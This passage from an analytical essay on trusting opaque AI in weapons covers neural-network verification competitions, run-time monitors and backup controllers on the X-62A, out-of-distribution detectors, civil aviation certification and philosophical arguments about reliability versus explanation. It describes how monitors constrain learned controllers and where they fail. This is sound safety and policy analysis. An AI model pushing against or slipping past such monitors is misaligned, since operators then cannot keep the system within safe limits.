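The last failure confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the old table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. In these cases the engineers had required behaviour they did not need, which no proof can reveal.

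Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors could in principle make one of their proofs wrong. Their proofs also cover only the advice itself. Showing that aircraft following it would never collide would require a further proof about how the aircraft move.

### The scale of verification in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The time limit was 116 seconds per case, or six hours in total. Part of this progress comes from faster hardware.

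The best tools first quickly compute bounds on every unit, then split cases only where those bounds are too loose. In the two-unit example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 3, so bounding them separately shows only that $y$ is at least 0. A tool would then have to take into account that the two units cannot both be off.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | Cases settled by the best tool |
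|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice in a defined encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | Sensible predictions when sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers with 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives tiny changes in brightness | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Not given | Label survives tiny changes in brightness | 38 of 60 |

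The people who proposed the two image tasks favoured hard cases, so these figures understate what the tools can do with an average photograph. The team behind the winning tool proposed the task with 100 labels and left out photographs that a simpler method could already verify. In the last task, the winning tool had earlier failed to settle three in ten of the cases within 1,000 seconds, compared with one in twenty of all the photographs tried. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and the tools had to show only that its label stayed the same when some of its input values changed, with the number changed ranging from one to all 150,528.

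Training a network so that tools can prove things about it tends to make it less accurate. One classifier in the last row of the table sorts small colour photographs into ten categories and is right 83.5 per cent of the time, whereas good ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. The best tool could prove that 66 per cent of the test photographs would keep their correct label if no brightness value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 8 levels, a similar network was right 57 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent of the photographs had proofs.

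The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool that finished fourth and one for the winner. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. An army would not need to trust the tools' code if the tools produced proofs that a much simpler program could check. The organisers list this as a long-term goal.

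### Why nobody can write down "hospital"

The ACAS Xu property can be specified because "directly ahead" is a range of angles and distances. To specify "if the building is a hospital, never label it military" in the same way, someone would have to describe, in brightness values, a region $X$ containing every possible photograph of a hospital. Nobody can write that description for a hospital or for a turret.

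Engineers therefore settle for proving a local property. They take one photograph $x_0$ that a person has labelled and prove that the network's label stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from $x_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$. For a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels and a change of up to two brightness levels, this covers as many as $5^{10{,}000}$ images, a number with almost 7,000 digits. But it probably doesn't cover a picture of the same hospital taken an hour later, when the shadows have moved. If the network mislabels the original photograph, the proof shows only that it gives all these images the same wrong label.

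A partial solution is to verify the classifier together with a second network that generates images. One task in the competition used a network that generates an image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers to vary the surroundings. The tools could then check whether the estimated distance stayed close to the chosen one across whole ranges of those five numbers. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it doesn't cover a hospital with a bombed roof if the network can't generate one.

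### A simple monitor and a safe way out

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unproved and check the aircraft's behaviour during flight, an approach called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic form, in which a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a limit and, if so, a switch transfers control to a backup controller. Only the monitor, switch and backup need verification, and all three can be short, handwritten programs.

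The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, follows this plan. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and when a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Suppose an F-16 is losing 100 metres of height a second, needs one second to roll level, and then gains 40 metres a second of upward speed every second. It will lose

$$100\times 1+\frac{100^2}{2\times 40}=225\text{ metres}$$

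before it stops descending, so the system must act above that height, with some margin. The calculation is the same whether the pilot is distracted, unconscious or a neural network. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona.

Machine-learning programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock combat with several layers of protection. The programs had to follow the training rules that bind human pilots. Safety trips could disconnect an experimental controller if the aircraft crossed preset limits, and the safety pilots on board could disconnect it by hand. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights. This record is encouraging, but it covers a small number of test flights.

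A sudden switch can spoil a manoeuvre that was close to a limit but safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore tested a gradual transfer of control on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It then finds the smallest margin $m$ to any limit during that turn, and mixes the pilot's command $u_{\text{pilot}}$ with the backup command $u_{\text{backup}}$:

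$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,m)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the software intervenes. If $m$ is in thousands of feet and $\beta$ is 2, the backup has 2 per cent of the control at a margin of 2,000 feet, 37 per cent at 500 feet and all of it at zero.

In five flights and 14 test scenarios, a pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and never crossed the virtual fence in the others. It exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than in the software's model. That model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the mathematical guarantee holds strictly only for a simplified aircraft. The altitude protection also started higher above the floor than necessary and made the aircraft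 bounce gently when the pilot kept pushing down. One of the researchers runs a company that develops such software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

A human flew all of these tests. The mathematics does not depend on who or what gives the commands, so it would also apply to a machine-learned pilot, but that pilot might push against a limit in ways that no test pilot tried.

The backup controller can be a black box too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, for a design that checks commands during operation without using any information about how either controller works inside. Broadly, the system always keeps a complete escape route that it has already checked. If a new command would leave it without one, it rejects the command and follows the stored route. In one case study, neural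 networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

All these designs need sensors that measure the danger, a reasonably accurate model of what happens next, and a safe backup action, all of which are available to an aircraft near the ground.

### Limits on area, time and targets

A commander can limit the damage from a bad classifier by limiting how many things it meets. If civilian vehicles pass through an area at a rate of $r$ per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that covers $A$ square kilometres for $T$ hours and wrongly attacks a share $q$ of them will make, on average,

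$$q\,r\,A\,T$$

such attacks. With six vehicles per square kilometre per hour and an error rate of 5 per cent, 20 minutes over ten square kilometres means 20 civilian vehicles and one expected attack. Ten minutes over one square kilometre means one vehicle and 0.05 attacks. Even if the classifier failed completely, the expected number in the smaller mission would be only one. That makes the limit useful exactly when the test results turn out to be wrong, provided that the estimate of traffic is right.

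A timer and a virtual fence are ordinary software, so engineers can verify them separately from the network. An enemy can still defeat the fence by feeding the weapon a false satellite position, so a second means of navigation is important.

Limits on target types give much less protection. A radar measurement enforces a limit such as "anything approaching faster than 600 metres per second", but a limit such as "tanks only" depends on the classifier and fails whenever the classifier does. PAX notes that some existing weapons require the user to set limits for every mission, while others offer a few ready-made modes. It prefers mission-specific settings because they force the user to think about what the mission requires.

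### Unfamiliar inputs and records

Engineers can add a detector that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that a person takes over or the weapon does not fire. The simplest version flags any photograph with a low confidence score. Liang, Li and Srikant tested this in 2018 on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar photographs, the detector also wrongly accepted 34.7 per cent of photographs from a different collection. Their improved method, ODIN, cut this to 4.3 per cent.

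These figures are probably too favourable for a battlefield. The researchers tuned ODIN with examples of the unfamiliar photographs, which an army cannot do for a vehicle it has never seen. Detection is also harder when unfamiliar things resemble familiar ones. In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported that the best earlier detectors had an AUC of 0.85 for two similar collections of photographs, and that using a network trained beforehand on a much larger collection raised it to 0.96. At ODIN's setting, an operator who sees 1,000 familiar vehicles a day would still get 50 false alarms. An enemy can also design a decoy to pass as familiar.

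Logs do not prevent failures during the mission they record, but they let engineers find repeated errors and notice when a model's performance declines over months of use. Logs of small inputs take little storage. A classifier that saves ten 10,000-byte photographs every second produces 360 megabytes in an hour. The log should also record each time a monitor intervenes, since frequent interventions may mean that the learned controller is operating in conditions it cannot handle. When a drone explodes on its target, its log is lost unless the drone has already transmitted the data, which jamming may prevent.

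### How civil aviation combines the methods

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the arithmetic given earlier, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Developers of conventional software meet such targets by documenting how each line of code follows from a requirement. This does not work for a learned model, because developers cannot trace the value of a particular weight, such as 0.37, to a requirement.

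The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an alternative in a March 2024 concept paper on systems that assist people or work with them. Developers must first define the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that their data cover those conditions and that the trained model behaves properly in all of them. EASA calls this learning assurance. A separate part of the paper covers ways to reduce the risk that remains when nobody can open the black box far enough, such as adding a monitor or a conventional backup.

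EASA still requires explanations suited to the people who use them. Engineers and investigators need enough information to analyse the model and reconstruct events, while a pilot needs an explanation that is relevant to the task and arrives in time to use. The guidance treats explainability as one safeguard among several, and how much a developer must provide depends on what the system does.

Formal verification is already part of this work. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on it in 2023, and Collins supplied the competition's networks for predicting how long aircraft parts will last. One property these networks must satisfy is that the predicted lifetime changes in the right direction when signs of wear increase. Seven tools settled all 62 cases in 2026. But these networks are maintenance aids with a few hundred inputs, and they are very different from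 a network that lands an airliner.

The rules were still unfinished at the start of 2026. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal based on its guidance, and it took comments until February. The industry standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that developers could follow to get learned systems approved, but it was still a draft in 2025. The 2024 guidance did not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, although this is a common way to train learned pilots.

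EASA's rules do not bind air forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that military certification developed around conventional systems and offers little clarity about AI-specific measures. An air force could borrow much of the civil approach for its aircraft. It would be harder to borrow for weapons, because an enemy, unlike weather or traffic, can deliberately create conditions in which the system was not tested.

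### Three systems, from strongest to weakest guarantees

| | Flight controller | Missile-defence classifier | Language model that proposes targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers can state exactly | Limits on height, g and position | Rules about speed, height and heading | Rules about dates, coordinates and format |
| Formal verification | Feasible for a small network | Feasible for tracks, but not for "this is a missile" | Out of reach for the whole model |
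| Backup action | Climb or turn away | None that is always safe | Wait, but no monitor can reliably tell when |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Easy to flag if a speed or angle is outside the tested range | Easy to flag for odd tracks, but not for a jet that flies like a missile | Hard to define for open-ended text |
| What limits can guarantee | Where the aircraft flies | Where and when the weapon can fire | That the model cannot approve a strike |

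The flight controller gets the strongest guarantees because instruments can measure the physical quantities that define its dangers. Engineers can keep the aircraft above 18,700 feet without knowing why the controller commands a descent. This does not show that the controller's tactics are good or that the aircraft it is chasing is hostile.

A missile-defence classifier that works on radar tracks may be as small as an ACAS Xu network. Engineers could prove that it never labels an object "missile" if the object is flying level at 250 metres per second and 10,000 metres, as an airliner does. This proof would be valuable, but it would not have covered the British Tornado shot down in 2003, because a missile could have produced the same track. If the engineers required the label "aircraft" for every track that either an aircraft or a missile could produce, some missiles would get through. If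 they required "missile", they would be proving that the classifier gives the crew the same wrong advice as in 2003.

Finding a safe backup action is also a problem. A learned pilot can break off and climb, but a battery that holds its fire loses the ship if the missile is real. The commander can still forbid shots in a corridor set aside for returning aircraft. A simple monitor can enforce this rule without any classifier, but it would also block shots at a missile that came down the same corridor.

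For a language model that proposes targets, size is the more obvious obstacle to proof. The competition's only benchmark on sentences used a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, and a model with 100 billion parameters is 25 million times larger. The classifier received each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and the proof did not cover the language model that produced them. The main problem would remain even with a faster tool, because nobody can state in terms of the model's input what makes a proposed target lawful or a summary of intelligence reports correct.

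Waiting is usually a safe backup for a planned strike, so the monitor is the difficult part here. Conventional software can reject a proposal if its coordinates are on a list of protected sites or its newest satellite image is more than 90 days old. These checks are worth having and engineers can verify them completely, but they depend on the records they use. In Minab, a list drawn from the same outdated database would not have protected the school, but a limit on image age might have stopped the proposal until somebody looked again.

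## Whether proven reliability can replace intelligible reasons

Engineers can limit a weapon's height or firing time without knowing why its network behaves as it does. Several philosophers go further and argue that once a system has proved reliable enough, or its operators know its behaviour well enough, armed forces can largely do without reasons for its outputs.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

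Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood since the mid-twentieth century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients got better. Some bioethicists conclude that doctors should likewise judge a diagnostic model by its accuracy in careful trials.

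They add that plausible explanations have often misled medicine. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, because their theory of how the disease spread implied that more surgery was safer. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations saved as many lives. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them, but the treated group developed more lung cancer than the comparison group.

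Defenders of this position can also answer the asthma case described earlier. The model accurately predicted deaths under existing care, but nobody had tested it on deciding whom to send home. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they can approve a model for particular decisions. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. In a trial with 900 patients, it had detected 87 per cent of those with the disease and cleared 91 per cent of those without it.

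This is a good argument against choosing a less accurate model merely because people can read it. A readable model may still lead to fewer final errors if operators catch more of its mistakes, but a trial that counted final errors would also show this.

War, however, rarely allows anything like a clinical trial.

| | Drug trial | Vehicle classifier in war |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Chance decides who gets the drug | Commanders use the classifier where they most need it |
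| Outcomes | Doctors examine the patients | Nobody may ever identify the wreck |
| Conditions | Most diseases change slowly | The enemy changes its vehicles on purpose |
| Consent | Patients agree to take part | Civilians on the road do not |

Missing data on outcomes can make a weapon look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a classifier leads to 200 strikes, 20 of them on civilian vehicles. Investigators later identify 60 per cent of the military wrecks, because troops advance along the roads where the enemy fought, but only 20 per cent of the civilian ones. They will record 108 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.6 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. More strikes would not correct the figure if investigators kept missing the same kinds of wreck.

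Missile defence may provide too few cases to prove a system reliable. Even if all nine of Patriot's engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003 had been independent successes, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below 28 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

An army can come closer to a trial by running a classifier in the background. Analysts label vehicles as usual without seeing the classifier's labels. Somebody then establishes the correct labels for a random sample, and engineers check both sets against them. Nobody acts on the classifier's labels, so its errors do no harm. This could work for reconnaissance and for software that proposes targets. An army would learn less this way about an autonomous weapon, because the weapon's movements and shots change what it meets next.

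Antibiotics are a closer comparison than aspirin because bacteria evolve resistance to them. Laboratories keep testing samples from patients, and doctors stop prescribing a drug that no longer works. An army could likewise keep testing its classifier on recent pictures of enemy vehicles. But a tank crew can cut branches for camouflage in an afternoon, whereas resistance usually takes months or years to spread.

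### Whether people are any more transparent

Human experts are black boxes too, as in the earlier case of the sergeant and the decoy. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that people therefore hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. Human decision-makers are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes in the first few seconds and later cite the applicant's finances as the reason.

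Zerilli and colleagues object in particular to a 2018 report by a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in some safety-critical fields, such as law and medicine, even if it was less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues argue that nobody asks judges or doctors for a comparable account of what happened in their brains.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in order to reject it:

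1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

Psychologists suggest that people resist the first premise because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Young (2022) describes this work, by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, for the British Psychological Society.

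Zerilli and colleagues still support some form of right to an explanation of machine decisions, but want it to resemble the explanations people give each other. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explanations in terms of physics, of design, and of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, people want to hear that reason rather than a description of her neurons. Everyday explanations mention only the important factors, and they usually explain why one thing happened and not another. For the vehicle classifier, such an explanation might be that it chose "military" over "civilian" because of the turret.

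This is close to what most people mean by an intelligible reason. The argument therefore weakens the case for demanding full access to a network's workings, but not the case for demanding reasons. An engineer would still have to show that the turret actually made the difference.

The second premise is also doubtful, because an army could have reason to hold machines to a higher standard even if people were just as opaque. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise defend higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

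One such ground is that people share a background with each other but not with a neural network. An officer knows from experience that darkness, distance and fear can make people misjudge what they see. When a sergeant says "it has a turret", the officer can assume that the sergeant knows what turrets are for and would not see one on a bus. Nobody could assume that of the network that used blue borders to identify aeroplanes.

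People, unlike networks, can also be held responsible for their decisions. An officer can question the sergeant, compare the answers with what other witnesses saw, and discipline a sergeant who lied. Machines are easier to test in one way, though, because an engineer can run a saved model a thousand times on slightly altered photographs, while nobody can put the sergeant back in the same moment.

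The third difference is that thousands of weapons may use copies of one model. Suppose 100 sentries each have a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a new type of bus for a military vehicle. If their errors are independent, two of them will make the mistake on average, and the chance that ten or more do is about 1 in 30,000. Now suppose 100 copies of one classifier replace the sentries, and the classifier has a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes it misidentify this bus. The average is still two errors, but there is a 2 per cent chance that all 100 copies make the mistake.

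If each of $n$ observers errs with probability $q$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two observers' errors, the variance of the number of errors is

$$nq(1-q)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation is 1.4 errors for independent sentries and 14 for identical copies. Human errors are not fully independent either. For example, the Army had trained all the Patriot crews to trust the system. A correlation of 0.1 between the sentries' errors would give a standard deviation of 4.6.

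Shared models also make repairs easier. Zerilli and colleagues point out that engineers can often remove a machine's bias by correcting its data, while contrary evidence may not change a prejudiced person's mind. With a neural network, engineers must also retrain the model, because training has already stored the bias in its weights. Once they have retrained and tested the model, every copy can receive the correction. But they first have to discover the flaw, and it can do much more harm before then because every copy shares it.

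### Trust in a process without insight into it

People trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, explains why this can be reasonable. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and call the result computational reliabilism. They think much of it extends to other uses of computers, provided suitable methods exist for establishing reliability.

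They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changes in the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Each can support trust in a vehicle classifier, but an enemy who adapts weakens all four.

Checks can show that a program calculates correctly and labels the test photographs correctly, but they cannot cover a disguise that the enemy has not yet invented. Agreement between several models may also prove little, because networks trained on the same photographs can all respond to the trees behind the tanks rather than the tanks themselves.

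A record of success loses value as the enemy learns. Suppose the enemy has a chance $h$ of discovering an effective disguise in any given week, and then keeps using it. If the classifier's error rate is $r_0$ before the discovery and $r_1$ afterwards, its expected error rate after $t$ weeks is

$$(1-h)^t\,r_0+\bigl[1-(1-h)^t\bigr]\,r_1$$

With $h$ at 5 per cent, $r_0$ at 2 per cent and $r_1$ at 60 per cent, the expected rate rises to 39 per cent after 20 weeks. If the army instead tests the classifier on fresh pictures every two weeks, and repairs or withdraws it as soon as it finds a problem, the expected rate never exceeds 8 per cent. Approval of a weapon's classifier should therefore expire, and sooner if the enemy learns fast.

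Armies can also have their own team play the enemy, with a copy of the classifier and a reward for every disguise that fools it. The resulting error rate is a better guide than an ordinary test score, but it depends on the team's skill, and a real enemy may be more inventive.

The need for expert knowledge also makes it harder for reliability to replace reasons, because experts have to decide which past cases resemble the next mission. If the classifier has a good record in desert and the army is about to fight in scrubland, they need some idea of whether the model responds to the vehicles or to the sand. That is knowledge of the model's reasons, though experts may have gained it by altering pictures rather than by reading weights.

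Reliability was at issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote publicly that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make them more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

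Amodei's objection was about reliability rather than opacity, so good test results could in principle have answered it. Neither side gave a failure rate in its statement or proposed a test that would settle the matter. A company has a commercial reason not to call its own product unreliable, which lends the claim some weight, although a reputation for caution can also be worth money. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide when a model is reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to decide, but the company knows more about how it trained the model.

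### Who needs explanations in the field

Wood (2024), a philosopher of military technology, thinks people overrate explanations but does not reject them. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood holds that explanations mainly help engineers, while soldiers need to know when a system will work and when it will not.

Many autonomous weapons already in service, such as missiles that home in on radars, use little or no AI, so techniques for explaining AI are irrelevant to them. If a weapon attacks without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Engineers could list its possible reasons beforehand, but the list would be either too long to use or incomplete, because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will encounter.

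Supervised weapons have an operator who could read an explanation, but the operator often has too little time. The explanation may also be poor. Wood repeats an example from Rudin in which a heatmap explaining why a network labelled a photograph a husky looked almost the same as one explaining why it might label it a flute. Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality. Commanders might assume that soldiers trained on one system can operate another because both provide explanations, and so cut the long practice soldiers need with each.

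The experiments described earlier support much of this, since explanations often failed to help people catch a machine's errors. But Wood's conclusion is about who needs the reasons, and engineers still need them. Commanders also need to know the limits that engineers find, in a usable form such as "do not use this near forests". If a model is too opaque for its engineers to find these limits, soldiers will have to discover them by accident.

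Wood is too optimistic about programs that fly fighter aircraft in close combat. These programs are probably opaque, but Wood thinks targeting mistakes are much less likely in that setting. In the Patriot and *Gettysburg* incidents, trained crews with good radars mistook friendly jets for threats. A program that flies very well could also pursue the wrong aircraft if it had to identify its opponent.

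Wood's account of the *Vincennes* also differs from the one by Kahn and colleagues given earlier. Wood blames poor teamwork and cites a view that the crew trusted the ship's combat system too much, not too little. On either account, the crew misjudged what they could learn from the system, and a technical explanation of its calculations would probably not have saved the airliner.

### Handlers and dogs

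Armies have long trusted animals whose minds nobody can inspect. Wood describes a pet Labrador, Buddy, who sniffs in at least six ways, depending for example on whether he is looking for food or has already smelled some. Wood can tell these apart and knows when to put Buddy on a lead, but a stranger sees only a dog sniffing. An animal psychologist might be better than Wood at explaining dogs in general but worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

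*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) turns the comparison into a proposal for military practice. Soldiers would become "handlers" of opaque systems and work with them from training to repair. During training they would see the data and the system's mistakes, and try to trick the system to learn its limits. On a mission they would decide whether to use it and bear responsibility for what it did. Afterwards they would help technicians find faults.

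The proposal has clear advantages over handing a finished product to a crew with a short manual. Soldiers who had spent weeks trying to fool a classifier would know more of its weaknesses than the Patriot crews of 2003 knew of their system's. The proposal also gives commanders someone to consult who has the authority to refuse a strike.

Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs in several ways. A fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once. Enemies can jam a machine or corrupt its training data, and it may fail in ways that don't resemble an animal's fear or excitement. Soldiers may also grow too attached to machines that are meant to be expendable. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests that a soldier could keep working with the same program while the army replaced the vehicle carrying it.

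Software updates are a more serious difficulty because a new version of a model may fail in new ways overnight, whereas a dog changes gradually. If a handler needs 200 hours with a model and can spend five hours a day on it, training takes 40 working days, or eight weeks. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, the handler would have to use each one before finishing the training. Handlers need either fewer updates or evidence that an update hasn't changed the model's behaviour in ways that matter to them.

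Using many copies of one model helps in one respect, because a handler who knows one copy knows them all. But a person who supervises 50 drones cannot watch each of them as closely as a handler watches a dog. Speed is also a problem. A dog's ears, tail and pace can warn its handler before it bites, whereas a missile-defence classifier may go straight from radar data to a confident wrong label without any outward sign. Wood hopes that well-trained gut feelings will give handlers a fast check, but those feelings depend on cues that the classifier may not give.

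Handlers of good systems would also see few errors. If a classifier is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and a handler sees 200 outputs a day for 40 days, the handler will see about eight errors, which may have eight different causes. Deliberate attempts to trick the system would produce more errors, though perhaps not the kinds that occur in war. Wood accepts that even someone who knows a system well cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment. The proposal could plausibly improve predictions in familiar conditions. Armies could test it by comparing handlers with ordinary operators, but Wood does not report such a test.

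### Judgement about when to use an opaque system

Wood and Rebera argue that, other things being equal, a commander should not use an opaque system if people or a more predictable system can do the job. They allow an exception because they treat judgement as a limited resource, which fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. A commander should consider an opaque system when making every decision without it would exhaust the judgement needed for later ones.

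Wood and Rebera give the example of a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened a second front. She might let an opaque system sort surveillance reports, or let it engage only incoming missiles and drones. Each option saves a different amount of her judgement and needs different limits. If she has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, they think she delegated too much. They also want superiors to take the choice away from officers who cannot judge their own limits.

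This test guards against using a black box merely for convenience. But it measures the commander's need, not the system's reliability, and an exhausted commander is likely to miss the system's mistakes. Fatigue also makes it harder for people to judge how tired they are. An officer who ends each day with almost no judgement left will have too little for a surprise attack at night. Wood and Rebera present good judgement as one layer of protection among several, and it cannot replace tests that rested people carry out beforehand.

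They also point out that a high accuracy figure can hide a problem. A system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, a detail that might make an officer hesitate to kill him. Similarly, Wood describes a system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of civilians nearby. Finding vehicles is a different task from deciding whether to attack them, so a test has to cover everything the army will leave to the machine.

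### When a track record could be enough

A system's users could reasonably accept proven reliability in place of reasons if four conditions all hold. The task must be stable, so that past cases resemble future ones. People must be able to check the outcomes, including errors that nobody reports. There must be enough independent trials to show that failures are as rare as the task requires. And something other than the model must limit the harm an undiscovered flaw could cause.

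The last two conditions affect each other. By the approximation given earlier, $n$ independent trials without a failure put the failure rate below about $3/n$. If an army then uses the system $N$ times, and each failure does harm $H$, the expected harm is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}\,N H$$

With 3,000 trials and 1,000 uses a year, this allows for one failure a year. If a failure puts a lorry out of service for a day, few people would demand an explanation of the model before using it. If each failure could kill 20 people, the same record allows for an expected 20 deaths a year. The army would then need far more trials, a tighter limit on what the system can do, or other evidence about how it fails.

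| Use | Stable task | Checkable outcomes | Many trials | Bounded harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting lorry breakdowns | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flying cargo along a fixed, empty route | Yes, away from the enemy | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a verified fence |
| Identifying missiles near a ship | No, the enemy can change them | Sometimes | Mostly in exercises | Only if friendly aircraft stay away |
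| Choosing vehicles to attack in a town | No | Rarely | Not in the same conditions | No |
| Proposing targets from reports | No | Often late or never | Many proposals, but few with a known truth | Only if people can check each target |

The first two uses could meet all the conditions, and requiring a readable model for them would bring little benefit if a black box had a better record. Engineers would still need enough information to repair the model, and someone would have to watch for changes in operating conditions. If the army moves its lorries from the desert to the Arctic, the breakdown model will need new trials before anyone relies on it again.
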